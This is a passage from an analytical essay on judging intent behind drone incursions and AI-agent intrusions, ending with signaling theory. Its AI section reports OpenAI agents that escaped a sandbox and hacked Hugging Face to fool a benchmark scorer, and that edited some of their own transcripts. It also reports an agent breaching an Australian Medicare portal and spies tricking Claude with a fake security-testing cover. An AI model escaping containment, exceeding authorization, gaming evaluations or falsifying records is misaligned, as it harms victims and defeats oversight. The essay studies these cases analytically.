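These drones were barely autonomous, since they followed a list, and a working modem would only have brought them closer to remote control. That keeps the problem fairly simple, because investigators only need to know what was on the list and what happened to the drone on the way. A drone that picks its own targets, or plans a new route when someone jams it, might contain only a general instruction such as "search this area for radars". Its software could then take it across a border without anyone having ordered it, and investigators might not be able to tell from its memory whether the operator had foreseen this.

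The investigation was slow even though the drones were simple. By March 2026, Polish investigators were still waiting for experts to confirm the type and number of the aircraft (European Pravda, *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025*, 2026). In October they closed the case without finding out who had ordered or directed the incursion. Rzeczpospolita learned that the investigators leaned toward the view that it was a deliberate test of Polish procedures, also meant to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles, but their official finding on the motive is classified.

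The number of drones, the distances and the SIM cards make a pure accident unlikely. But they fit either a planned test or routes that Russia drew near the border without caring where the drones ended up. Poland's leaders had to decide on the first morning what to call the incident and how to respond.

### Diverted drones in Romania and Latvia

The Romanian government itself offered the milder explanation for the drone that hit its territory. The drone, which struck an apartment building in Galați on May 29, 2026, carried 50 kilograms of high explosive and injured two people, according to Just Security. President Nicușor Dan identified it as a Russian Geran-2 and suggested that Ukrainian air defenses had probably hit it and changed its course.

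An explanation that partly excuses a rival usually deserves more weight than an accusation. But Romania had its own reason to play the incident down, because calling it an attack would have created pressure to respond. Its military told the public that this was a conflict at the border with consequences for local people.

Vladimir Putin refused even the milder version and suggested that the drone might have been Ukrainian. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, told citizens of the EU that "the peaceful sleep is over". Medvedev's remark doesn't prove that Russia sent the drone on purpose, because a government can exploit an accident it didn't plan. An innocent operator would also have had reasons to deny everything, since accepting Dan's account would have meant admitting that the drone was Russian and perhaps paying for the damage. What a government says after an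 incident is therefore poor evidence of what it wanted beforehand, unless it also hands over something it would normally keep secret, such as its flight data.

Electronic interference can also divert a drone. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals it steers by, so it drifts. Spoofing replaces those signals with false ones. Suppose a drone is flying west to Lviv, about 70 kilometers from Poland, and a spoofer makes it calculate that it is 100 kilometers east of its true position. It will fly steadily past Lviv and come down some 30 kilometers inside Poland. On radar, this can look much more like a deliberate incursion than a jammed drone's drifting would.

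Observers can check for jamming, because it will disrupt satellite navigation on other aircraft in the area too. But jamming is so common close to this war that they would probably find some even on a night when Russia sent a drone across deliberately. Finding jamming therefore shows that the crossing could have been an accident, but doesn't make an accident much more likely. Finding none would be more informative, since it would rule out one of the main innocent explanations.

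In May 2026 three Ukrainian drones strayed into Latvia, probably because of Russian electronic warfare, and one exploded at an oil storage facility. The incident contributed to the Latvian prime minister's resignation. Ukraine had been attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic and had no reason to attack a country that supports it.

An armed drone can cross into a NATO country and hit a valuable target there by accident. If the drone had been Russian, many people would have treated the choice of target as proof that the strike was deliberate.

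### What repetition adds

The drone in Galați was at least the 28th Russian drone to enter Romanian airspace, according to an Institute for the Study of War count that Just Security cites. Geography accounts for much of this, because Russia attacks Ukrainian ports just across the Danube from Romania. Whether 28 is a lot depends on how many drones Russia fired at those ports. It would be an ordinary error rate out of several thousand, but hard to explain as error out of a hundred.

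Repeated crossings are better evidence of what an operator knows. After 27 crossings, another could not have surprised Russia, and it could have moved its routes away from the river or stopped attacking the ports. An operator that continues without such changes has accepted the risk, even if it would prefer every drone to land in Ukraine.

NATO's ambassadors came close to this position on August 12, 2026, after further incidents. NATO (2026) announced that they had met about airspace violations in Poland and Romania and recent drone incidents, and had expressed solidarity with the affected allies. *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026) quoted them as saying that Russia "bears full responsibility". They also described the incidents as evidence that Russia was increasingly willing to take risks, according to a German report, *NATO-Staaten verurteilen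 Luftraumverletzungen durch Russland* (2026). This accuses Russia of recklessness, and NATO can support that charge from the record without proving that anyone in Moscow chose a target in Poland or Romania.

A month later, NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania and Russian ship fires flares* (2026) reported that it had probably entered from Belarus and spent about 30 minutes in Lithuanian airspace, flying along the edges of populated areas. Bomb-disposal experts neutralized an explosive device on board. Lithuanian authorities declined to comment on where the drone came from or what it was for until they had investigated further.

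On the same day, Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, called the incident part of a broader pattern of Russian aggression and provocation. She may well have been right, since Germany, Britain and others had accused Russia of sabotage and other plots in the preceding weeks. But this reasoning risks being circular. If each unclear case counts as deliberate because of earlier cases that were also unclear, the pattern can grow even though no one has established that any of them was deliberate. The Lithuanian investigators were right to keep the question open, because Ukrainian drones carrying explosives had also strayed into the Baltic states that year.

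The incidents have continued. In October, Voxeurop's *An alert every two days* (2026) described Spanish F-18s shooting down Russian drones over Romania. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported that four drones and dozens of what looked like weather balloons headed from Belarus toward NATO territory on the night before November 11, and that jets twice failed to bring down a drone over Lithuania.

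### Hiding among accidents

Three days after the Lithuanian shootdown, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, warned that Russia was planning drone strikes on NATO countries that it would pass off as accidents. Katola (2026) reported in *Russia plans “accidental” drone strikes on NATO countries, Tusk says* that the purpose could be to test whether the alliance would act if an attack on a member might have been a mistake.

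Disguising attacks as accidents would make sense because real accidents are so common. Suppose ten drones a year stray into a country by accident, and its government will retaliate only if an incident is more likely than not to be deliberate. An attacker adds two strikes that look like the accidents. Each of the 12 incidents now has a 17 percent chance of being an attack, so the government doesn't retaliate against any of them. The attacker could carry out up to nine strikes a year, and each incident would still be more likely to be an accident. It could also jam more heavily, which would cause more real accidents and let it hide more strikes among them.

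For an operator whose drones really do malfunction, the same arithmetic is bad news. If the attacker gets greedy and adds 15 strikes, each incident has a 60 percent chance of being deliberate. The government starts to retaliate, and ten of the 25 incidents that it punishes are accidents. An honest operator says "it malfunctioned", and so does the attacker, so the words do nothing to separate them. The honest one could offer its launch records and the route it had loaded. It would be giving away how it plans its raids, though, and the other side might suspect that it had edited the files. (Warning others that a drone is out of control is another option, and one that militaries can agree on in advance.)

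An attacker who wants a strike to pass for an accident can't make it too accurate, too large or too frequent, and has to carry it out where drones do stray unintentionally. Such a strike may work as a test of NATO's reactions or as a way to frighten people, but it would be a poor way to destroy an air base.

### Responding to effects

A government can also respond to what a drone does, regardless of what anyone intended. Governments already commonly do this when dealing with the drone itself. In May 2026 a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. In June a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*), and the Latvian army attributed the incursion to Russian electronic warfare. Neither response required anyone to believe that the operator was hostile. A drone with a warhead is just as dangerous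 to the people below when it is lost, and shooting it down doesn't kill a pilot.

Polish prosecutors reasoned in much the same way about the September 2025 shootdowns. They found that the soldiers had acted out of necessity and within their powers, although they never identified who had sent the drones (Puzio, 2026, *Umorzone śledztwo w sprawie rosyjskich dronów*).

Shooting also has risks. *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (hromadske, 2026) recounted that a missile from an F-35 hit a house in the village of Wyryki that night. Other missiles missed their targets and landed in a field and a forest. Two days later, the UN Security Council heard that Russian drones had reportedly damaged homes in Wyryki. A government that responds to effects can also be wrong about who caused them.

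Jamming a drone is gentler than shooting it down, although jamming over land can send the drone into someone's house. In February 2026 a Swedish patrol boat was following a Russian intelligence ship when the ship launched a drone, which flew toward Malmö, where a French aircraft carrier was anchored. The Swedes jammed the drone and it disappeared from their radar. They knew who had launched it and could guess what it was sent to look at, which is more than most observers know.

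Responding to effects is more controversial when the response targets the state that sent the drone. The argument for it is that the excuse loses its value. If Russia has to answer for every drone that lands in Romania, it gains nothing by calling one an accident, and it has a reason to keep its routes away from the border. The observer needs to establish only whose drone it was and what it hit. (Whether unintended harm also counts as an unlawful use of force is a separate legal dispute.)

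The main objection is that this punishes real accidents, including some that the operator could not have prevented. It can also weaken deterrence. If a stray drone and a planned strike bring the same punishment, a state that has already lost a drone over the border has less reason to hold back from a strike.

NATO has not applied such a rule consistently. If the drone's owner is responsible, Russia must answer for Galați and Ukraine for the oil facility in Latvia. If whoever knocked the drone off course is responsible, Ukraine must answer for Galați and Russia for Latvia, assuming Dan was right about the Ukrainian air defenses. The alliance tends to blame Russia either way. When a Ukrainian air-defense missile crashed in Poland in 2022, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said that this was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia was responsible, because the crash was a direct result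 of its attacks that day. There is a good moral argument for blaming the aggressor for a war's consequences. But it depends on judging who started the war, and it would not help two countries at peace decide what to do about a drone that crossed between them.

A more workable version would separate compensation from punishment. Whoever launched a drone would pay for the damage regardless of the reason, but sanctions or force would require evidence that the operator had aimed it across the border or had knowingly let the crossings continue. Ukraine would then owe Latvia for the oil facility, which seems harsh but bearable. But a state may refuse to pay, or may find the price low, since a military might learn how NATO responds for the price of repairing an apartment building.

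## AI agents inside other people's networks

A company that finds an intruder in its computers often has better records than a country that finds a crashed drone. Its machines log which files the intruder opened, which passwords it tried and when. The company may still be unable to tell what the break-in was for, because break-ins with very different purposes start the same way.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

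The scholar Ben Buchanan explained in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state has to take the same steps to steal secrets from a rival's network as to shut it down in a war. It has to get in, learn the network's layout, collect passwords that open more of it and secure a way back. Preparing to sabotage a well-defended network can take months, so a state that wants the option in a crisis has to break in during peacetime, perhaps without any plan to use it.

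States also break into networks for defensive reasons. In one of Buchanan's examples, the US National Security Agency got into the computers of Chinese military hackers to find out whom they would attack next. If the Chinese had noticed, they would have seen an American intelligence service deep inside a military network, and could reasonably have prepared for an attack. Jervis's security dilemma therefore applies to network access as well as to battleships.

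An intruder's intentions are in some ways harder to read than a navy's. A rival can watch a navy grow over years, but it usually discovers an intrusion suddenly, and the intruder can't offer reassurance without admitting to the break-in. The rival may also get no warning before an attack. An attacking boat normally has to reveal itself some distance from its target, whereas a spy and a saboteur can have the same access to a server, with the same passwords, until the saboteur gives the order to delete everything.

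An intruder's choice of network is sometimes a better clue to its intentions than anything it does there. A spy might want to steal personnel files, but would find little worth reading in a water plant's control systems. In February 2024, American agencies accused a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon of preparing to disrupt infrastructure in the United States, partly because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage.

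### An intruder nobody recognized

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, faced this problem in July 2026. Its monitoring software flagged an intrusion, which the company disclosed publicly three days after the last recorded action. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent carried out the break-in from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the agent, and it named no operator and suggested no motive for the attack.

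The company had plenty of evidence. It eventually recovered 17,613 of the intruder's actions, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident. They ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days.

Nobody can read a log like that by hand in time to act on it, so Hugging Face used AI to analyze it, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

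On July 16, Hugging Face thought the intruder was using either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable model without such rules. Both guesses were sensible but wrong. The main model was an unreleased prototype whose maker had reduced its safeguards to test it.

### What the behavior revealed

The best clue to the intruder's purpose was the data it opened. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27. The intruder had access to things that would have been more valuable to a thief or a spy, but the only customer content it opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI can hack.

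A clue this specific can make even a far-fetched explanation likely. Suppose that only one intruder in 1,000 is after the answers to a test and that such an intruder always sticks to test material, while one in 10,000 of the other intruders would open only those datasets by chance. The probability that this intruder was after test answers is then 91 percent. But an observer who had never heard of an AI agent breaking into a company to cheat on a test would have left that explanation out of the calculation.

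The intruder had also collected far more than test material. OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials for cloud services and the company's internal messaging, and gained administrator-level control over parts of its systems. These actions fit someone preparing sabotage as well as they fit someone looking for a particular file without knowing where it is.

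Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, pointed out that the agent had marked every destructive command it sent to Hugging Face's cloud services as a simulation, so nothing was deleted. He concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This is good evidence against an intruder who wanted to do damage that weekend, but much weaker evidence against Buchanan's patient saboteur. A saboteur preparing for a later crisis would not want to delete anything yet, but would want to know whether a real deletion would work, which a simulated one can reveal.

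Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the intruder was trying to mislead its pursuers. By the end of the month, it said that most of the actions had failed and led nowhere. Some of the apparent decoys may have been failed attempts. Thousands of failed attempts by a human intruder would suggest either foolishness or a deliberate distraction, but software can make that many with little effort, so the number is weak evidence of deception.

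The agent also appeared to run on software made for security research. This was weak evidence of a test, since criminals use the same tools.

In its July 27 timeline, Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion had been an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym by stealing the solutions. By then OpenAI had admitted that the agent was its own and was helping with the timeline, so the conclusion does not show that Hugging Face could have worked out the motive from behavior alone. The July 16 disclosure is better evidence on that question, because Hugging Face had already analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and published no motive, although it may have withheld suspicions while the police were involved.

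### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not know who was behind the intrusion either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in its research systems led OpenAI staff to an account on an outside service where AI agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 OpenAI sent the credentials to Hugging Face so that it could revoke them.

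When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel a number of credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favorite detail is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by making this request.

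Together, these matches are very strong evidence of who ran the agents. An unrelated intruder would be unlikely to have the same stolen credentials and use the same storage account. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, since it could also have meant that the intruder had broken into OpenAI.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI staff had been measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had made the models less likely than usual to refuse to attack systems. Each company had logged only part of what happened, and their first accounts of the break-in did not agree. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called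 the difference material, and only later reports combined the two accounts.

An operator may have all the records of a system's activity and still not understand them. OpenAI could have known more sooner, because on June 27 its staff had traced suspicious activity in its research systems to an earlier run of the same test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

### What the admission added

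Once observers knew who ran the agents, they could infer the operator's purpose with fair confidence, since a company evaluating its models had no evident reason to attack a platform it used itself. But to learn what the agents themselves were trying to do, someone had to read what they had written while they worked.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and the company gave them more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that about 700 agents had taken part. They also corrected the motive both companies had given. The agents put most of their effort into learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and stealing solutions mattered less.

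| | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, July 21 | Wijk and colleagues, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Purpose of the break-in | None offered | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Number of agents | A "swarm", no number | No number | About 700 |
| Main evidence | The victim's logs | Both companies' records | The agents' recorded reasoning |

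According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, which they had obtained by cheating. They had read a public description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. The version OpenAI was running did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

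Goal-recognition methods that assume efficient behavior would have struggled with this case, because the break-in was a very inefficient way to pass the test. It made sense only given a false belief, and the victim's logs were unlikely to contain any sign of that belief. Hugging Face's inference about the agents' goal was still nearly right. It would have been accurate enough for deciding whether to expect another attack from OpenAI, but less useful for predicting which files the agents would open next.

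Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that his company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. This is plausible for OpenAI's staff, but the reasoning published in August shows that some of the agents knew they had no permission. Forlini had suggested in July that the models might not even have thought of what they were doing as cheating. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and considered it risky, then put the goal first. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and joined anyway, because they wanted to help the others and thought the results would be useful.

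Even these records were not entirely reliable. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places. The changes were small, and the agents aimed them at the scorer rather than at people. Still, an operator could honestly hand over records that its own agent had edited, and the observer would then have to trust the agent as well as the operator.

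### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier says that the same incident would have been an international crisis if it had involved a Chinese company's model. He is probably right, even though the logs would have been identical.

Observers could have checked only some of the Chinese company's claims. Matching credentials would have proved that the company ran the agents, but not that the agents were taking a test. An intelligence service could send agents to steal code and afterwards describe the operation as an evaluation that got out of hand. The five test datasets would still have counted in the company's favor, but American officials would have considered espionage more likely from the start. They would also have wanted to see the transcripts, and a Chinese company might well have refused to let American investigators read them for six days.

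Observers have also misread human intruders. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker who had coached them.

Schneier also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet. The comparison is fair with respect to harm, but Morris deliberately released a program that would enter other people's computers. The court that upheld his conviction ruled that this was enough to convict him, whether or not he meant to cause damage. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to stay isolated, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue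 that the staff knew enough after June 27 to expect an escape, which is closer to recklessness than to intent.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Neither OpenAI nor the victim noticed anything at first. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

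Documents that the government later gave to parliament show how the news traveled:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
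| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 24 | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which may explain the first 54 days but does not explain the next 29. OpenAI then emailed an address where the public reports security flaws, and presented the message as a notice about a "security vulnerability". Someone skimming that inbox could have taken it for a tip from a researcher, when the sender's own software had used the flaw to break in. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

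Officials depended on OpenAI for much of what they knew. The agency's staff could test the portal and confirm the flaw, which showed that the break-in was possible. They also knew what information the portal held. It was non-sensitive, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, so the possible harm was limited whatever the agent had been trying to do. But staff could not learn from the portal what task someone in OpenAI's research team had given the agent, so they had to rely on OpenAI for that.

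Prime Minister Anthony Albanese repeated the explanation about research into medical spending. He said there was no evidence so far that the agent had accessed personal information, much as OpenAI had written in its email. He called the breach unacceptable, criticized the delay, and ordered a review that would also cover whether anyone had committed an offense. This was a sensible response to a story he could only partly check, because the review could determine who was responsible for the delay without first settling the motive.

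Suppose that Services Australia had found the intrusion itself in June. It would have seen an unknown agent enter a government health system before dawn and take files that were not public. If it had compared notes with the health institute, it would have learned of an attempt there too. A foreign intelligence service collecting Australian health data would have been a reasonable first guess, and the agency would have had no company's explanation to set against it until September. (Proposals to give agents identifiers, and to oblige companies to notify victims, are aimed at this delay.)

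Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to report it. In the other case, Hugging Face raised the alarm first, and OpenAI made the connection within days because it could compare a public description of the intrusion with its own findings. When a victim publishes what it has seen, even without knowing whose agent it was, an honest operator has a chance to recognize its own software.

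### A hostile operator and a deceived model

In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also disclosed that it had uncovered a campaign in which the human purpose was plainly hostile. A group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in.

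The spies told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defenses. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anyone who saw only the model's transcripts might have mistaken the operation for an authorized test.

At Hugging Face, the agents' reasoning was the best evidence of what had happened, and it supported the operator's claim that nobody had ordered the attack. In the espionage campaign, the same kind of evidence would have supported a false account. An agent's reasoning can reveal the goal the agent is pursuing, but it can reveal the operator's purpose only if the operator told the agent the truth, which a spy has an obvious reason not to do.

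Anthropic detected the campaign because it could see accounts on its service working against dozens of organizations, while each victim could see only the intrusion into its own network. Anthropic could also see that people were choosing the targets and collecting the results. The activity did not fit security testing, because no security company tests 30 unrelated clients that way without their knowledge. A model's maker can see none of this when the operator runs a downloadable model on its own computers.

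Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own logs. Anthropic's attribution to China may well be correct, but readers could not check it from the report. The company also had a commercial interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it was watching them.

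AI agents may also weaken some of the evidence investigators have traditionally used to attribute intrusions. Human hackers keep office hours, take holidays, misspell words in their own languages and reuse favorite tools, whereas an agent works around the clock and writes fluent English for anyone. If a spy agency, a criminal gang and a careless laboratory all used the same model, their intrusions could look very similar. Investigators would still have evidence from what operators choose or pay for, such as targets, accounts and servers, which is what connected OpenAI to Hugging Face.

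### Three suspects and incompatible responses

The stakes are higher when an intrusion kills people and a government has to respond before it knows whose agent was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), a RAND report published in October, describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise about such a case. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

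The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attacks. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and their motives were still unknown.

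In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

- **China.** The attack would be an act of war. The United States should respond forcefully and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** The United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI.** The United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

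The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. They therefore wanted a way to attribute AI attacks quickly, and many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. The government would then rely on the AI industry to identify the culprit, even though it might be an AI company, as it was in Australia with OpenAI.

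The exercise was small and exploratory. The researchers chose a scenario that emphasized loss of control, made small changes to it between runs, and did not try to measure how often groups chose each response, so the results can't predict what a real council would do. Still, they show that people with relevant experience found it hard to set aside the question of who was responsible, even when the damage was the same.

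The scenario also gave the players a confirmed attribution after only a week. OpenAI took 11 days from the first recorded action to link its agents to the activity at Hugging Face, even though both companies were cooperating and no one had died. In Australia, OpenAI took almost two months to notice and another month to tell the government. Identifying an operator that was trying to stay hidden would presumably take even longer.

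Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. It is harder to decide whether to go further while the investigation continues.

Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI. Mobilizing against China when a rogue AI is responsible causes 10 units of harm, because it destroys the cooperation needed to stop the agents. Seeking China's help when China is responsible causes 4 units. Taking only the neutral steps causes 2 units in either case, because the attack continues. To minimize expected harm, the president should mobilize only if the probability that China is responsible is above 80 percent, seek China's help only if it is below 50 percent, and take only the neutral steps in between.

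The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. In this example, fear of further attacks makes waiting more harmful. If the neutral steps have a harm of 3 instead of 2, they are never the best choice on their own, and the president should mobilize against China once the probability that it is responsible passes 71 percent. At that threshold, the United States could be preparing for war with the wrong culprit more than a quarter of the time.

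## Signals sent through machines

A government suspected of unleashing AI agents would deny it whether or not it was guilty. An observer who receives any message about intent has to ask whether someone with the opposite intent would have sent it too.

### Signals and indices

In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, Jervis based a theory on the difference between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action meant to influence what others believe about the sender. Honest and dishonest senders can produce it about equally easily, so it proves nothing by itself. An index is evidence that is hard to fake. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an index either requires a large sacrifice or is closely tied to what the actor is.

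A boat's radio call announcing a seabed survey is a signal, while the size of its fuel tank is an index. A boat with fuel for 20 kilometers can't attack a port 200 kilometers away, whatever its operator says.

Many clues can be faked, but faking them has some drawback. A hull that sits low in the water suggests a heavy cargo, but an attacker who loads half a ton of explosives can leave half a ton of fuel ashore, and the boat will float at its usual height. The boat loses some range, which hardly matters if the target is close. Once operators learn which clue an observer relies on, they have a reason to look for a trick like this.

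Removing the crew also removes some useful indices. A boat is probably not about to explode if people are sunbathing on its deck, and few people can fake panic convincingly over the radio. A program provides no such evidence, and its owner can rewrite it without changing how the boat looks.

Signals that are easy to send still work when both sides want the same thing. If a survey boat has lost its steering, its operator and the captain of a nearby warship both want to avoid a collision, so a radio call helps both. Navies can agree on such calls and on markings in advance. The call becomes unreliable when an attacker would also gain by sending it.

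### When a signal separates two kinds of operator

A costly signal can solve this problem if a peaceful operator can afford it and a hostile one can't. Let V be what an operator gains if the observer trusts it, and let c be the cost of sending the signal. The signal identifies the peaceful operator when

$$c_{\text{peaceful}} < V < c_{\text{hostile}}$$

Suppose the captain offers to let the gray boat pass if its operator first lets a boarding party open the payload bay. The captain's trust is worth 10 to a peaceful or a hostile operator. A peaceful operator would lose 3 from the delay and from letting strangers see its equipment. A hostile operator would lose 15, because it would have to dump its explosives beforehand and give up the attack. Agreeing would leave the peaceful operator 7 better off and the hostile one 5 worse off, so only the peaceful one agrees.

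Small changes to these numbers can make the signal useless:

| Situation | Peaceful operator's gain from agreeing | Hostile operator's gain from agreeing | What the captain learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 7 | −5 | Only a peaceful operator agrees |
| A hidden compartment cuts the hostile operator's cost to 6 | 7 | 4 | Nothing, because both agree |
| Secret sensors raise the peaceful operator's cost to 12 | −2 | −5 | Nothing, because both refuse |
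| Trust is worth 20 to the hostile operator | 7 | 5 | Nothing, because both agree |

The case of the secret sensors is probably common among armed forces. A navy with a harmless survey boat may refuse inspection to protect its sonar, and the captain would be wrong to treat the refusal as an admission of hostile intent. The last case is also realistic, because the captain's trust may let an attacker get close enough to sink the ship, which is a larger gain than a surveyor would get from finishing a map.

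An imperfect inspection can still deter an attacker. Suppose the boat has a hidden compartment that the boarding party finds with probability q. If they find it, the attacker loses 15 and gains no trust. If they miss it, the attacker gains 10. Trying to get through is worthwhile only if 10(1 − q) is greater than 15q, or when q is below 40 percent. An inspection that would find the compartment half the time should therefore deter an attacker facing these gains and losses.

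In practice, some peaceful operators will refuse an inspection and some hostile ones will agree to it. Suppose that 90 percent of peaceful operators would agree, as would 10 percent of hostile ones. If a captain initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a boat's operator is hostile, agreement lowers that estimate to about 5 percent and refusal raises it to 79 percent. If the initial estimate is 2 percent, refusal raises it only to 16 percent, so the boat is still probably harmless.

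Inspecting the hull is less useful when the danger is in the software. A hostile operator who plans to send the boat new instructions that evening to ram something loses almost nothing by agreeing to the inspection. An attacker can copy legible motion just as easily.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

In international politics, a state usually has to create the cost itself. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader can tie their own hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. Or a state can sink costs by paying for something immediately, such as a troop mobilization.

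These methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two differences allow four combinations, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added the two that were missing. Installment costs come due in the future whether or not the sender keeps its word. Reducible costs come first, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

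| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Building test facilities, licensing algorithms |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public promises to test models, votes in international bodies |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of AI chips |
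| Reducible | At the start | Yes, it can offset the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Reducible costs are the least intuitive. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. These steps cost something up front but would have made a war less harmful to the United States, so they made its threat to fight more believable. Khrushchev received the hospital report just before he proposed a settlement, but he had other alarming reports that day, so it is hard to say how much this one mattered.

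Those preparations would not have reassured anyone. Much of the theory of costly signals deals with threats, in which the sender wants to look willing to fight. An observer of an unfamiliar drone often needs evidence of peaceful intent instead, and a signal of that intent must be harder for an aggressor to send than for a peaceful sender.

Several of CSET's examples do badly on that test. A state planning an attack wants its weapons to work, so it would be as willing as a peaceful state to build a test facility. The facility is fair evidence that the state is trying to prevent accidents, but weak evidence about its plans. Accounting for AI chips is more promising, because a government hiding a military project has more to lose when outsiders count its chips. Disclosures by AI developers need to pass the same test. CSET also warns that companies and governments may view the costs differently,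 so an observer could mistake a company's routine business decision for a message from its government.

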